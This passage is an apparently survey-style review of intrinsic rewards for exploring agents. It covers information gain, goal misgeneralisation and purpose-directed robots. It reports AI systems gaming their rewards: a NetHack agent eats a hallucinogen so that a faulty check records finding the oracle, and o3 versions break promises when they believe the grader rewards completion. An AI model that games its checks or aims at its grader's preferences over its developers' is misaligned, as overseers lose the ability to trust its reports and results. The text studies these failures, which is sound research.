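The coin tosses add no information gain, because they do not change the agent's beliefs about the alarm. Every policy that maximises information gain inspects if the discount factor is below 1 or the number of steps is fixed.

Without discounting, this advantage disappears. An agent that inspects gains 1 bit at once and an average of 1 more by listening for the alarm, while an agent that plays gains its 2 bits entirely by listening. Over an unlimited run the totals are equal, so inspecting earns no more reward than playing.

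Discounting can also make exploration worse. Suppose one action reveals a single fact now, worth 1 bit, while another reveals both that fact and a second 1-bit fact, but only after 100 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later 2 bits are worth only 0.73 bits now, so the agent chooses the first action and may never learn the second fact.

Viteri and colleagues also show that how an agent measures changes in its beliefs matters. In another example, four coins lie under covers. The agent can see all four at once, or see three one at a time and never see the fourth. The table gives the undiscounted reward for each choice.

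| Reward | Four coins at once | Three coins in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in beliefs (Brier gain) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change in beliefs | 1.88 | 3 |
| Squared change in the square roots (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |

There are 16 possible arrangements, each with a probability of 1/16. Seeing one coin doubles the probability of eight arrangements and rules out the other eight, so the absolute changes in probability add up to 1. Seeing two more coins, one at a time, brings the total to 3. Some arrangements become more likely after one coin and impossible after the next, and the agent earns a reward for both changes. Seeing all four coins at once earns less because each probability moves straight to its final value. Both of the rewards that favour three coins had led the agent to choose inspection in the alarm environment, so a reward that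 succeeds in one environment may not succeed in another.

Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain and Brier gain do reward every strict improvement in exploration if two conditions hold:

1. There are finitely many possible worlds, where a world is one complete way the environment might respond.
2. The agent starts by giving each of them a probability above 0.

In that case a decoder that is accurate on average can't be badly wrong in any one world. With 1,000 equally likely worlds and an average error of 0.0001, the error in a single world is at most 0.1. The alarm has infinitely many possible delays with ever smaller probabilities, so a decoder can be badly wrong about an unlikely delay and still have a small average error.

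For information gain, the guarantee also holds for an infinite set of worlds if the total uncertainty is finite and the set is "compact", which roughly means that it contains the limit of any series of ever more similar worlds. The set in the alarm example is not compact. As the delay grows, its worlds approach one where inspection indicates that the alarm will ring but it never does, and that world is not in the set.

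### Four more rewards

Viteri and colleagues built separate environments for three rewards based on states. In each environment, one opening action reveals a hidden fact about how it works. The table describes the policies that maximise each reward.

| Reward | Chance of revealing the fact | Error | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| State entropy | 0 | 1/2 | A random move spreads the agent's visits more evenly |
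| DIAYN | 0 to 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/2 | Two skills must lead to different states, so only one can reveal the fact |
| Maximum occupancy | 1/3 | 1/3 | Revealing leads to one outcome and the alternative to two, and all three should be equally likely |

The errors do not rank the rewards, because the environments differ.

Compression progress, a relative of learning progress, rewards an agent when updating its model lets it describe its stored data more briefly. Viteri and colleagues consider two buttons. One reveals a hidden fact as a 0 or 1, the other gives a random 0 or 1, and either result then repeats forever. A compressor cannot distinguish the two kinds of history if it has no information about which button is which. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for any such compressor, at least one arrangement of the buttons lets an agent earn the maximum reward while learning nothing about the fact.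 Other policies may earn the same reward and also learn the fact.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau had encountered the problem with surprise more than a decade earlier, while designing ideal "knowledge-seeking agents". A 2011 version earned reward for observations it considered improbable. This works in worlds without randomness, where an observation is uncertain only if the agent doesn't yet know which world it is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that rewards for surprise and information gain coincide in such worlds. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that in a world with randomness the 2011 agent might stare at an untuned television forever.

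Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) switched to information gain in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. Their agent, KL-KSA, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including random ones, and gives simpler environments a higher starting probability. No real computer could run it in full. They prove that it does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the results of actions it does not take.

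*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2017) tested small versions of these agents on a 10 × 10 grid. When a tile beside the starting point produced random symbols, two surprise-seeking agents stayed to watch it, while KL-KSA explored normally. Without that tile, KL-KSA visited 98.8% of the reachable squares in 200 steps, compared with 86.9% and 72.7% for the surprise-seeking agents.

KL-KSA's result fell to 77.2% when its model assumed that the grid contained exactly one reward dispenser in an unknown place. Once the agent had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn and moved at random. How much an information-seeking agent explores therefore depends on what its designer left uncertain.

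KL-KSA's guarantee about actions it does not take resembles the decoder test, but it covers only what the agent could still do from its current position. An agent that has chosen to see three coins can satisfy the guarantee, because none of its remaining actions reveals the fourth. Viteri and colleagues compare policies from the start, so they count missing the fourth coin as a loss. The absolute and Hellinger rewards that lead to this choice come from the same 2013 paper as KL-KSA.

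Orseau and colleagues also prove that KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps, where it would have nothing more to learn. Traps are harder to avoid for an agent that must eventually do as well as possible in every environment, because it can't rule out that a dangerous action is the best one until it has tried it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that, under an assumption about its environment, such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated. The decoder test also has no term for damage, so a fall counts against a policy only through the evidence that the agent can no longer collect.

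### Scoring exploration directly

Viteri and colleagues construct an objective from the decoder test itself. They make an infinite list of short plans that comes arbitrarily close to every plan the agent could carry out in a finite time. A policy π then receives the score

J(π) = 1 − Σ wⱼ ℓⱼ(π)

where ℓⱼ is the error that remains, after as much time as the agent likes, in reproducing what plan j would have shown. The weights wⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The score rises with every strict improvement in exploration, in any set of worlds, and in the alarm environment only policies that always inspect achieve the maximum.

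Sometimes no policy can explore completely. Suppose an agent can read only one of two hidden facts, and it reads the first with probability s and the second otherwise. Its errors are then (1 − s)/2 for the first fact and s/2 for the second. Reducing one error increases the other, so the compromise depends on how the designer weights them.

The score is also impossible to compute in general. Suppose an agent can wait or reveal a hidden fact. At step t it runs some computer program for t steps, and it reveals the fact as soon as the program finishes. If the program never finishes, the agent waits forever and learns nothing. A method that could calculate the score of every such policy could determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. The same argument applies to any score that satisfies the decoder test and ranks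 revealing above waiting forever. Scores may still be computable for a restricted set of policies.

Viteri and colleagues could calculate the errors for very short runs. They took 22 sets of four or eight possible worlds and, for each set, found the best three-step policy under several objectives. One objective minimised the average error in reproducing all 128 possible three-step plans. They then tested the policies on the hardest of 32,768 four-step plans. The policy from this objective had a lower error than the one from Brier gain in 18 sets, the same error in two and a higher error in two. This objective had an advantage because it optimised a shorter version of the test.

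Viteri and colleagues also minimised the largest error instead of the average, while requiring at least as much Brier gain as the average-error policy had earned. The new policies did better than the average-error policies in 15 of the 22 sets of worlds and worse in six. In 21 sets, neither policy's history could reproduce the other's, so the two policies had mostly learned different things. In an earlier test on ten sets of worlds, with a different measure of success, a similar objective never beat Brier gain and lost to it five times. Viteri and colleagues designed the 22-set comparison after looking at the cases, so it does not establish that minimising the largest error is generally better.

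### What an agent may learn in training

These proofs concern the history that an optimal policy collects in a single run, but a real agent needs many runs to find a good policy. If it trained on the same alarm machine each time, its early random choices would include some inspections, so the stored data would contain the answer even if the final policy never inspected. Another learner could use that data, much as saved policies from Groth and colleagues' robot arm preserved skills that the last policy had lost. But if each run used a new machine with a different alarm, earlier inspections would reveal nothing about the current one.

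How much an agent learns from the display could also change during training. The ideal agent knows from the start how the buttons and colours work, but an ordinary world model would have to learn this, so at first it would learn something from playing with the display. An agent that had not yet found the best policy for earning surprise might also still inspect some of the time. Further training on the same reward would then make its exploration worse. Viteri and colleagues did not train any agents, but the alarm environment is simple enough that researchers could test this by counting how often an agent inspects as training continues.

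## Where unintended behaviour comes from

In the alarm environment, unintended behaviour comes from the reward formula, which gives the most reward to policies a designer would not have chosen. Unintended behaviour has at least three other causes: something may distort the agent's estimate of its reward, two rewards may interact badly, or training may produce a policy that pursues something other than its reward. A designer needs to know the cause because a fix for one can be useless for another. For example, more training only makes an agent better at exploiting a badly chosen formula.

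### From the designer's wish to the agent's behaviour

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three levels. The ideal objective is what the designer has in mind, including safety requirements that may go unstated. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm optimises. The agent incentives are what the resulting agent pursues.

Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, whose explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce. Humans instead pursue things such as food and sex, which used to serve that incentive fairly reliably. Hunger made people eat enough when food was scarce, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that obesity and drug addiction now kill more people in rich countries than starvation does.

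In ordinary machine learning, designers usually reward what they want directly. For example, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. Intrinsic rewards are less direct, because hardly anyone wants prediction error for its own sake. The designer wants a robot to learn about its surroundings, and guesses that rewarding surprise will make it do so.

The table gives an example of each cause and a sign that would help to identify it.

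| Cause | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | A robot earns the most by writing random symbols in a notebook | The unwanted behaviour really does earn more reward than the intended one |
| The estimate | A robot dog turns from something unpredictable to a blank wall, and its falling error looks like learning | The behaviour earns less when the designer measures the quantity properly |
| The combination | A game-playing agent eats a hallucinogen and "finds" the character it was looking for | The behaviour disappears when the designer removes either reward |
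| The policy | An agent trained to fetch a coin runs past it | The agent could easily earn more reward, but doesn't |

To use these signs, a designer has to measure the reward accurately and know what other behaviour was possible. Viteri and colleagues could do both for their imaginary machine, but with a real robot the designer may only see that it keeps doing something odd.

### A language model's taste as a reward

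The hallucinating agent comes from Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, who trained agents to play NetHack. In this game the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects treasure, and the program generates new levels for every game. Motif turned the preferences of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, into an intrinsic reward:

1. An existing agent played many games at different stages of its training. On 10 to 20% of screens, NetHack shows a short message, such as one reporting that a door has opened.
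2. Llama 2 compared about 500,000 pairs of screens by their messages. For each pair, it chose the message that suggested better play, or neither.
3. A small network learned to give each message a score r that reproduced these choices. It estimated the probability of preferring message 1 to message 2 as e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)), so a message with a score of 2 would beat one with a score of 0 about 88% of the time.
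4. A new agent trained with these scores as its reward. Messages in the bottom half earned nothing, and the reward for the rest fell with the cube of the number of times they had appeared in that game. A second appearance was worth an eighth as much as the first.

This reward is intrinsic in that the agent computes it from its own observations, but it also reflects human opinions about good play that Llama 2 learned from its training text. The usual prompt added hints by mentioning gold, monsters and going down the dungeon. The reward worked well without those hints, but better with them.

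Agents trained only on Motif's reward got higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. The score-trained agents hurried to deeper levels, where the monsters were too strong for them. Motif's agents stayed alive longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. Agents trained on both rewards scored highest.

Motif's reward also discouraged agents from killing their pets, which the score had encouraged. Each player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points and stops it from killing monsters that could earn the player points later. The score-trained agents killed their pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on Motif's reward, although that figure varied a lot between runs.

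### Dreaming of the oracle

In a harder task, the agent received a reward for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down in one branch of the dungeon. Other methods that did not learn from expert play had made no meaningful progress. When given both Motif's reward and the task reward, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, yet it almost never left the first level.

The agent had learned to stay near the start for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and immediately ate the corpse. While the agent was hallucinating, the game displayed other monsters as characters from elsewhere in the dungeon. The agent then approached a monster and, unusually, did not attack it. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle. The test for success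 checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the oracle, so the task was recorded as complete.

Klissarov and colleagues give no separate success rate for this trick. But the oracle is never on the first level, so nearly all the recorded successes must have been hallucinations.

The Motif paper calls the general problem misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that produce acceptable behaviour separately produce unacceptable behaviour when an agent optimises both. That description fits the results, but the task reward was already faulty because it rewarded the agent for finding anything that looked like an oracle. An agent trained on the task reward alone never exploited this fault, probably because it could not survive long enough to discover it. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive, and a more capable agent might have found the same trick with the task reward alone.

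The relative size of the rewards must also have mattered. With the weights that Klissarov and colleagues used, finding the oracle was worth 500, while a message scoring one standard deviation above the average was worth 0.1 on its first appearance. One hallucinated oracle was therefore worth 5,000 such messages, so the agent had little incentive to look for anything else once it had stumbled on the trick.

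When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, Llama 2's preferences changed enough that the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. The task reward was the same in both cases. A designer who inspected the two prompts, or the task reward, would have had no obvious way to predict which agent would cheat.

Klissarov and colleagues also fixed the faulty check, so that finding the oracle counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents with both rewards still sometimes succeeded, though less often. They were able to solve the task as intended, but the trick had evidently been easier.

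Another problem is that a reward drawn from human knowledge may assume abilities that the agent's body lacks. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, which are useful to a human player, but the agent had no actions for using them in the version of the game used for the score task. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the penalty for repeated messages, the agent got stuck in endless loops, trying to do things that it could not do.

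### Running past the coin

In the oracle task, the unintended behaviour came from pursuing the rewards too well. An agent can also learn to pursue something other than its reward, even when the reward has no fault. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the reward used in training the intended objective, and the one the agent appears to pursue in a new environment the behavioural objective. In goal misgeneralisation the two differ, so the agent acts capably in the new environment but earns little reward. If the agent just gets stuck or falls over, its abilities have failed to transfer, which is a different problem.

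To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two probabilities for the path τ that the agent takes:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

An agent's path looks purposeful if its average probability is higher among agents that pursue some reward than among arbitrary policies, which need not pursue anything. Langosco and colleagues calculated both averages in a small grid world, but the calculation is impractical for larger problems.

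In their best-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin on the way.

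The number of coins an agent collects can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent running through a level often hits the coin by accident. The difference of 3.63 percentage points might come from avoiding monsters and lava better rather than from pursuing the coin.

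The agent might have learned to look for the wall at the end of the level rather than to run right. Langosco and colleagues tested both explanations, and the results favoured running right. They also found that the agent's policy had learned to move in a particular direction, while the network that estimates future reward had learned to assign high value to a location. It can therefore be misleading to ask which single goal an agent has.

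More varied training helped a lot. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test. In a similar experiment, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. But a little variety is not always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

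A means to the goal can also become a goal. In another maze, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. The test had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the real objective or provides more frequent feedback. The same effect helped Singh and colleagues' box-opening agent.

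### Intrinsic rewards and old habits

All these experiments used extrinsic rewards, but a curious agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose it trains on levels of *Super Mario Bros.* where new scenery always lies to the right. An agent that has learned to run right and one that has learned to seek surprise would behave the same way in these levels, so training does not distinguish between them. If the designers then stop training the agent and put it in a level that extends to the left, it may run right until it hits a wall and stay there.

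If learning continues, an intrinsic reward may correct this mistake. The wall soon becomes predictable, so the reward for running into it falls and training pushes the policy to try something else. This correction doesn't depend on finding a coin, as it would for an agent trained to fetch coins. It could still come too late if the mistake damages the robot first.

Kutscher and colleagues stopped the learning before they tested their simulated flies in the dark. One fly with an empowerment reward kept turning right. The reward may have favoured such turning, or the policy may have had no useful response to darkness. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring how much reward the fly would earn on the ball for turning and for other movements.

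Training in stages can also lead to unintended behaviour. The preferences that Brown and Young's agents kept from the first stage affected how they learned the second target. If both targets had the same colour, for example, the agents came to value that colour more and learned less about the new shape than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could change the agents' final preferences. Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from the training history, using a model with only a few variables.

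A robot that explores with an intrinsic reward and then practises a task also learns in two stages. Its early preferences might therefore persist after the designers remove the reward that caused them. The maze experiments do not establish this, because both stages used extrinsic rewards, but a similar experiment with a curiosity-driven first stage would be easy to run.

It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to follow. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more in that case. A prediction based on one set of mazes may therefore fail in another.

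### Policies that aim at the grader

The coin-trained agent did not need to know that it was receiving a reward. A language model may know a great deal about how people train and test language models, so it can learn to aim for high scores from the program that grades its answers, known as the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. In Ecoffet and colleagues' terms, the agent's incentive is then close to the explicit incentive but departs from the ideal objective. The departure is hard to see in training, because a model that does what the grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

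Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred completing the task. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that did not include safety training.

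| | Broke promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. They had their large effect when they led it to believe the grader preferred honesty, which suggests its honesty depended on what it thought would earn reward. On 14 coding tests, the o3 versions also became more inclined during training to follow the grader's supposed preferences instead of those of users or developers.

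The increase may not happen in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open language model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this result doesn't contradict the measurements on o3, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

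The difference may come from how varied the training was. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, an agent can succeed at each task either by reasoning about what the grader wants or by using a skill specific to that task. Each approach improves with use, and some of the improvement carries over to similar tasks. If reasoning about the grader has an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, then adding more kinds of task makes the agent more likely to end up relying on it. The post warns against taking the model's details too seriously because the model leaves out, for example, any way for specific skills to help with reasoning about the grader.

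In CoinRun, varied training removed a misleading clue. The mathematical model suggests that variety could also favour a strategy that works everywhere, including one the designers do not want. Both could be true, because a random coin position makes "run right" less useful but not "find out what earns reward".

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which pressures in training make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several models and training procedures.

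This evidence comes from language models and theory, not from robots. A network that turns joint readings into motor commands may have no representation of a grader. Many intrinsic rewards also involve no outside grader, because the agent's own world model supplies the score. The findings are more relevant to a robot controlled by a language model, which may well have learned how its designers judge its behaviour.

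### Is surprise the purpose?

Unforeseen behaviour can also be a design goal. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) argues for systems that keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. By that standard, a system has failed if its designers can foresee everything it will do.

Ecoffet and colleagues observe that humans used the reasoning abilities evolution gave them to question their desires, and came to value justice, creativity and much else that does little for reproduction. They argue that almost everything people consider worthwhile came from departing from evolution's explicit incentive. An agent that departs from its own incentive might therefore turn out morally better than one that obeys it.

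The comparison with evolution looks less reassuring from the designer's position. Humans approve of what evolution produced because they judge it by human values. If evolution had been a designer who wanted as many descendants as possible, birth control would have been a serious failure. The people who build a curious robot are in that designer's position, and they have no guarantee that the values the robot develops will suit them.

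Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argue in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) that constant novelty makes a system hard to predict and control, and that developers should settle its safety before deployment. This is difficult because nobody can approve a list of behaviours in advance if the system's purpose is to go beyond any such list.

Ecoffet and colleagues also point out that small changes at the start of an open-ended process can have large effects later, although they think that broader patterns may be predictable. Cloos and colleagues left language-model agents to play on a simulated island. The runs support both points, since they diverged but drew on a similar range of activities. Knowing that an agent will probably build towers is useful, but it would not have helped the designers foresee the trick of throwing objects in mid-jump.

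Much of the disagreement disappears if discovering behaviours is kept separate from using them. A simulated arm can try anything, and its designers can inspect what it has learned before they transfer any of it to a real arm. Hughes and colleagues' argument is strongest for exploration in the simulator, while Sheth and colleagues' is strongest for the transfer. The inspection still takes work, as Groth and colleagues found with their saved policies.

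The separation no longer holds for a robot that keeps exploring in somebody's home. Every experiment takes place in the real world, so the people living there suffer the consequences of a bad one. This makes the case for settling safety first much stronger, even if it means giving up some discoveries.

### Which surprises do harm

Some surprising behaviour has been useful. Groth and colleagues' curiosity-driven arm learned on its own to lift cubes, and the curiosity-driven agent scored highly in *Bowling*.

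Other unintended behaviour is merely useless. An arm that keeps rolling a die, for example, wastes time and electricity. Most failures in experiments with intrinsic rewards are of this kind, and a designer can usually notice them and start again.

Whether a surprise is harmful often depends on the setting. When the *Pong* emulator stopped responding, the researchers lost a game, but the same fault in software that controls a motor could injure someone. The hallucinated oracle was no use to anyone who wanted the agent to explore the dungeon, but it helped the researchers find the faulty check.

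Physical robots with intrinsic goals have caused almost no documented harm. Ecoffet and colleagues mention a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner that punctures its own bag to collect the same dirt again, and another that breaks a vase because it has never encountered anything fragile. The first has an extrinsic reward, for collecting dirt. The damage to the Open Ant's feet was real, but it came from the ordinary strain of learning to move.

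This record provides little reassurance, because few such robots have existed and researchers have chosen their surroundings carefully. Sony's robot dog had a baby's play mat, and Zhang and colleagues' robot arm played in a simulator. Even a long trial without accidents would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a robot explored for 100 hours without one, and accidents happened at random at a constant rate, that rate could still be as high as one every 33 hours, at the 95% confidence level.

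## Tying intrinsic goals to what people want

The formulas for surprise, learning and empowerment contain nothing about the people a robot works among. Researchers have proposed several ways to account for those people. A robot could receive a description of what its user wants, or a reward found by testing many candidates. It could earn reward for increasing people's control instead of its own, or explore freely within limits that people set.

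### From a purpose to a goal

Curious robots get hooked on whatever surprises them, and a real house never runs out of surprises. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, warn that such a robot may learn a little about everything and not much about its user's tasks. It may also search inside a personal bag or enter a forbidden room. Their framework uses three terms:

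- A purpose is what a user or designer wants, such as "fruit sorted into different containers".
- A desire is the robot's internal version of a purpose. The designer hardwires some desires, called needs, such as keeping the battery charged. The robot learns others, called missions, from its user.
- A goal is a state of one particular place that satisfies a desire. In one kitchen it might be apples in a pot and pears on a plate, and in another, bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case.

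Desires do not depend on the place, so the robot can take its mission into a kitchen it has never seen and work out the goal there. A desire matches a purpose if both pick out the same states of the world everywhere:

S_user(d) = S_robot(d) for every place d

For a place d, S_user(d) is the set of states that satisfy the user, and S_robot(d) is the set of states that satisfy the robot's desire. The user and the robot can sense the world quite differently, as long as the two sets match. Baldassarre and colleagues call this "triangular alignment". They accept that the sets may match only partially, and suggest measuring the overlap.

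Suppose a kitchen has two apples, two pears and two containers. There are 16 ways to put all the fruit in the containers, and the user wants one of the two that keep the apples in one container and the pears in the other. If the robot took its mission to mean "put some fruit in each container", it would accept 14 of them, and might stop with an apple and a pear in each. But in a kitchen with one apple and one pear, the user's goal and the robot's reading allow the same two arrangements, so a user who tested the robot only there would see no mistake. The agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin had the same kind of ambiguity in its training.

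Even a robot that understood fruit sorting perfectly could have a good reason to look inside the bag if it also had a need to collect pictures of fruit, which is one of the framework's examples. To prevent this, the designer or user has to add an "avoidance purpose", which gives certain states a negative value. The robot then has to recognise which bags are personal and which rooms are forbidden in every house it enters.

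Baldassarre and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which a user discovers such a gap. The robot's mission is to visit people during the day, but it also visits them at night because night visits are neither rewarded nor penalised. The user then adds a 10-point penalty for night visits. This correction is sensible, but the user thought of it only after seeing the robot do the wrong thing.

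### Purposes in the laboratory

The framework belongs to PILLAR-Robots, a research project funded by the European Union. As part of the same project, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested a purpose-directed robot arm in simulation. Three cubes (red, green and blue) and two boxes surrounded the arm. The user gave a purpose such as "learn to manipulate blue objects", and a language model chose the relevant objects from a list that the vision system had produced. The arm started near one of them and explored with three equally weighted rewards:

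r = disagreement + near + lifted

The first term is the curiosity reward based on disagreement among world models. "Near" is 1 when the gripper is within 15 cm of a relevant object, and "lifted" is 1 when the object is at least 5 cm above its starting height. Each is 0 otherwise.

Cartoni and colleagues then asked the arm to reproduce 24 target images. The tasks included reaching for cubes, pushing them and placing them in a box. They compared the arm with LEXA, an agent with the same curiosity reward but no purpose, and with an agent rewarded for changing its surroundings. The purpose-directed arm did much better with the cube its purpose referred to. It learned to pick up that cube and put it in a box, which the other two did not begin to learn. It did somewhat worse on unrelated tasks. Most conditions had only three training runs.

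The two handwritten bonuses may explain more of this success than the user's words do. "Blue objects" leaves a language model little to interpret, and an arm that lifted the blue cube and held it up would receive both bonuses at every step. Curiosity probably still contributed, because the arm also learned to push the cube, which neither bonus directly rewards. But if a user wanted the blue cube left on the table, someone would have to write different bonuses.

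Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, had language models write the rewards as well. One model discusses the purpose with the user, a second breaks it into weighted missions, and a third writes a drive for each mission. As in homeostatic agents, a drive measures how far the robot is from satisfaction. If the red apple belongs on the right half of a table, the drive is

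D = max(0, 0.5 − x)

where x is the apple's position from left to right. An apple at 0.2 gives a drive of 0.3, and an apple at 0.5 or beyond gives 0. The table's edge does not appear in the formula, so an apple that had rolled off on the right would also count as a success if the sensors still reported its position.

An expert checked each set of drives. The system did very well at sorting coloured cylinders into baskets, but 6 of its 15 attempts at stacking cylinders by size were invalid. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute the failures to ambiguous descriptions of the purpose. Repeated runs produced essentially the same drives when the description was precise, but often produced different ones when it was ambiguous. The researchers suggest that the robot should go back to the user when the runs disagree. That would be an easy check, although it would miss a mistake that the language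 model made in the same way every time.

They also connected the system to a robot that had to put a red cylinder in a box, and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot consistently succeeded in three or four steps, close to the practical minimum. Generated drives can therefore direct a robot through a short task, but this task had no forbidden object or place.

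Larger tests may follow. CORDIS's *Purposeful Intrinsically motivated Lifelong Learning Autonomous Robots*, a progress report on the project up to March 2025, reports that real-world testing had begun and that demonstrations were planned in farming and food, educational entertainment, and industry and retail, but it gives no success rates.

### Searching for a reward

A designer who can recognise good behaviour, but does not know which reward would produce it, can try many rewards and keep the best. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the optimal reward function as

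r* = argmax E[F(h)]

Here h is the full history of an agent that learns from reward r during its lifetime, F is a fitness measure that scores this history, and E is the average over a chosen set of environments. Given the agent, the environments, F and a list of candidate rewards, the search produces a reward function.

In their experiment, each agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not count towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not thirsty. This difference of 0.04 taught the agent to drink. Rewards based only on hunger led to less eating. Some other rewards favoured drinking so strongly that agents were rarely thirsty but ate too little.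 Singh and colleagues' box-opening agent also depended on getting a small difference in reward right.

The winning reward suits the worlds used in the search. If the agent moved to a world where it could eat while thirsty, the same 0.04 would cause useless trips to the water. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulated birth and death, and found that the environment affected which rewards evolved. Too much food stopped evolution, while sparser food, or food that moved periodically, led to smaller rewards for moving. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food.

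Trying every candidate soon becomes impossible. Even with one life of 75,000 steps per candidate, 3,240 candidates need 243 million steps, which would take a robot making ten decisions a second about nine months. Some later methods learn the reward gradually instead. They give the reward function adjustable settings η and repeatedly move them in the direction that raises fitness:

η ← η + α ∂F/∂η

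The step size α is small. To find the slope ∂F/∂η, the program has to trace how a change in the reward affects what the agent learns, then what it does, and finally its fitness. Another way to obtain a reward without writing it by hand is to use a language model's preferences, as in Motif.

In each case the designer still has to specify something. With evolved rewards, the designer doesn't need to decide how many points a drink is worth, but does have to write F and choose the environments. Suppose F counts correctly sorted fruit and none of the training kitchens contains a personal bag. A reward for searching every closed container may then win, because agents trained with it find more fruit and never do anything that F counts as harm. A wider search would not help, since it would only find rewards that raise the same incomplete F more effectively. An agent also has to spend its whole life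 with a bad reward before the search can reject that reward, so for physical robots most of the search would have to happen in simulation.

### Giving people more control

An assistant can try to increase a person's empowerment instead of its own. Du (2023), in *Human-Centric Reward Design*, illustrates the advantage with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer the person's goal mistakenly chooses B. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening the other two wouldn't increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. Du also tested this approach on simulated pilots in a landing game. It had a higher success rate than the baseline for every type of pilot except one with delayed reactions, for which the two were about equal.

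However, an assistant usually works around more than one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, which then reappeared somewhere else. The assistant trained either to maximise the user's empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander.

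Yang and colleagues then compared the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with its empowerment under an assistant that acted at random:

D = J_random − J_trained

J is the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode. If D is above 0, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The experiment used 400 generated layouts, 100 for each kind of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost control.

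| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
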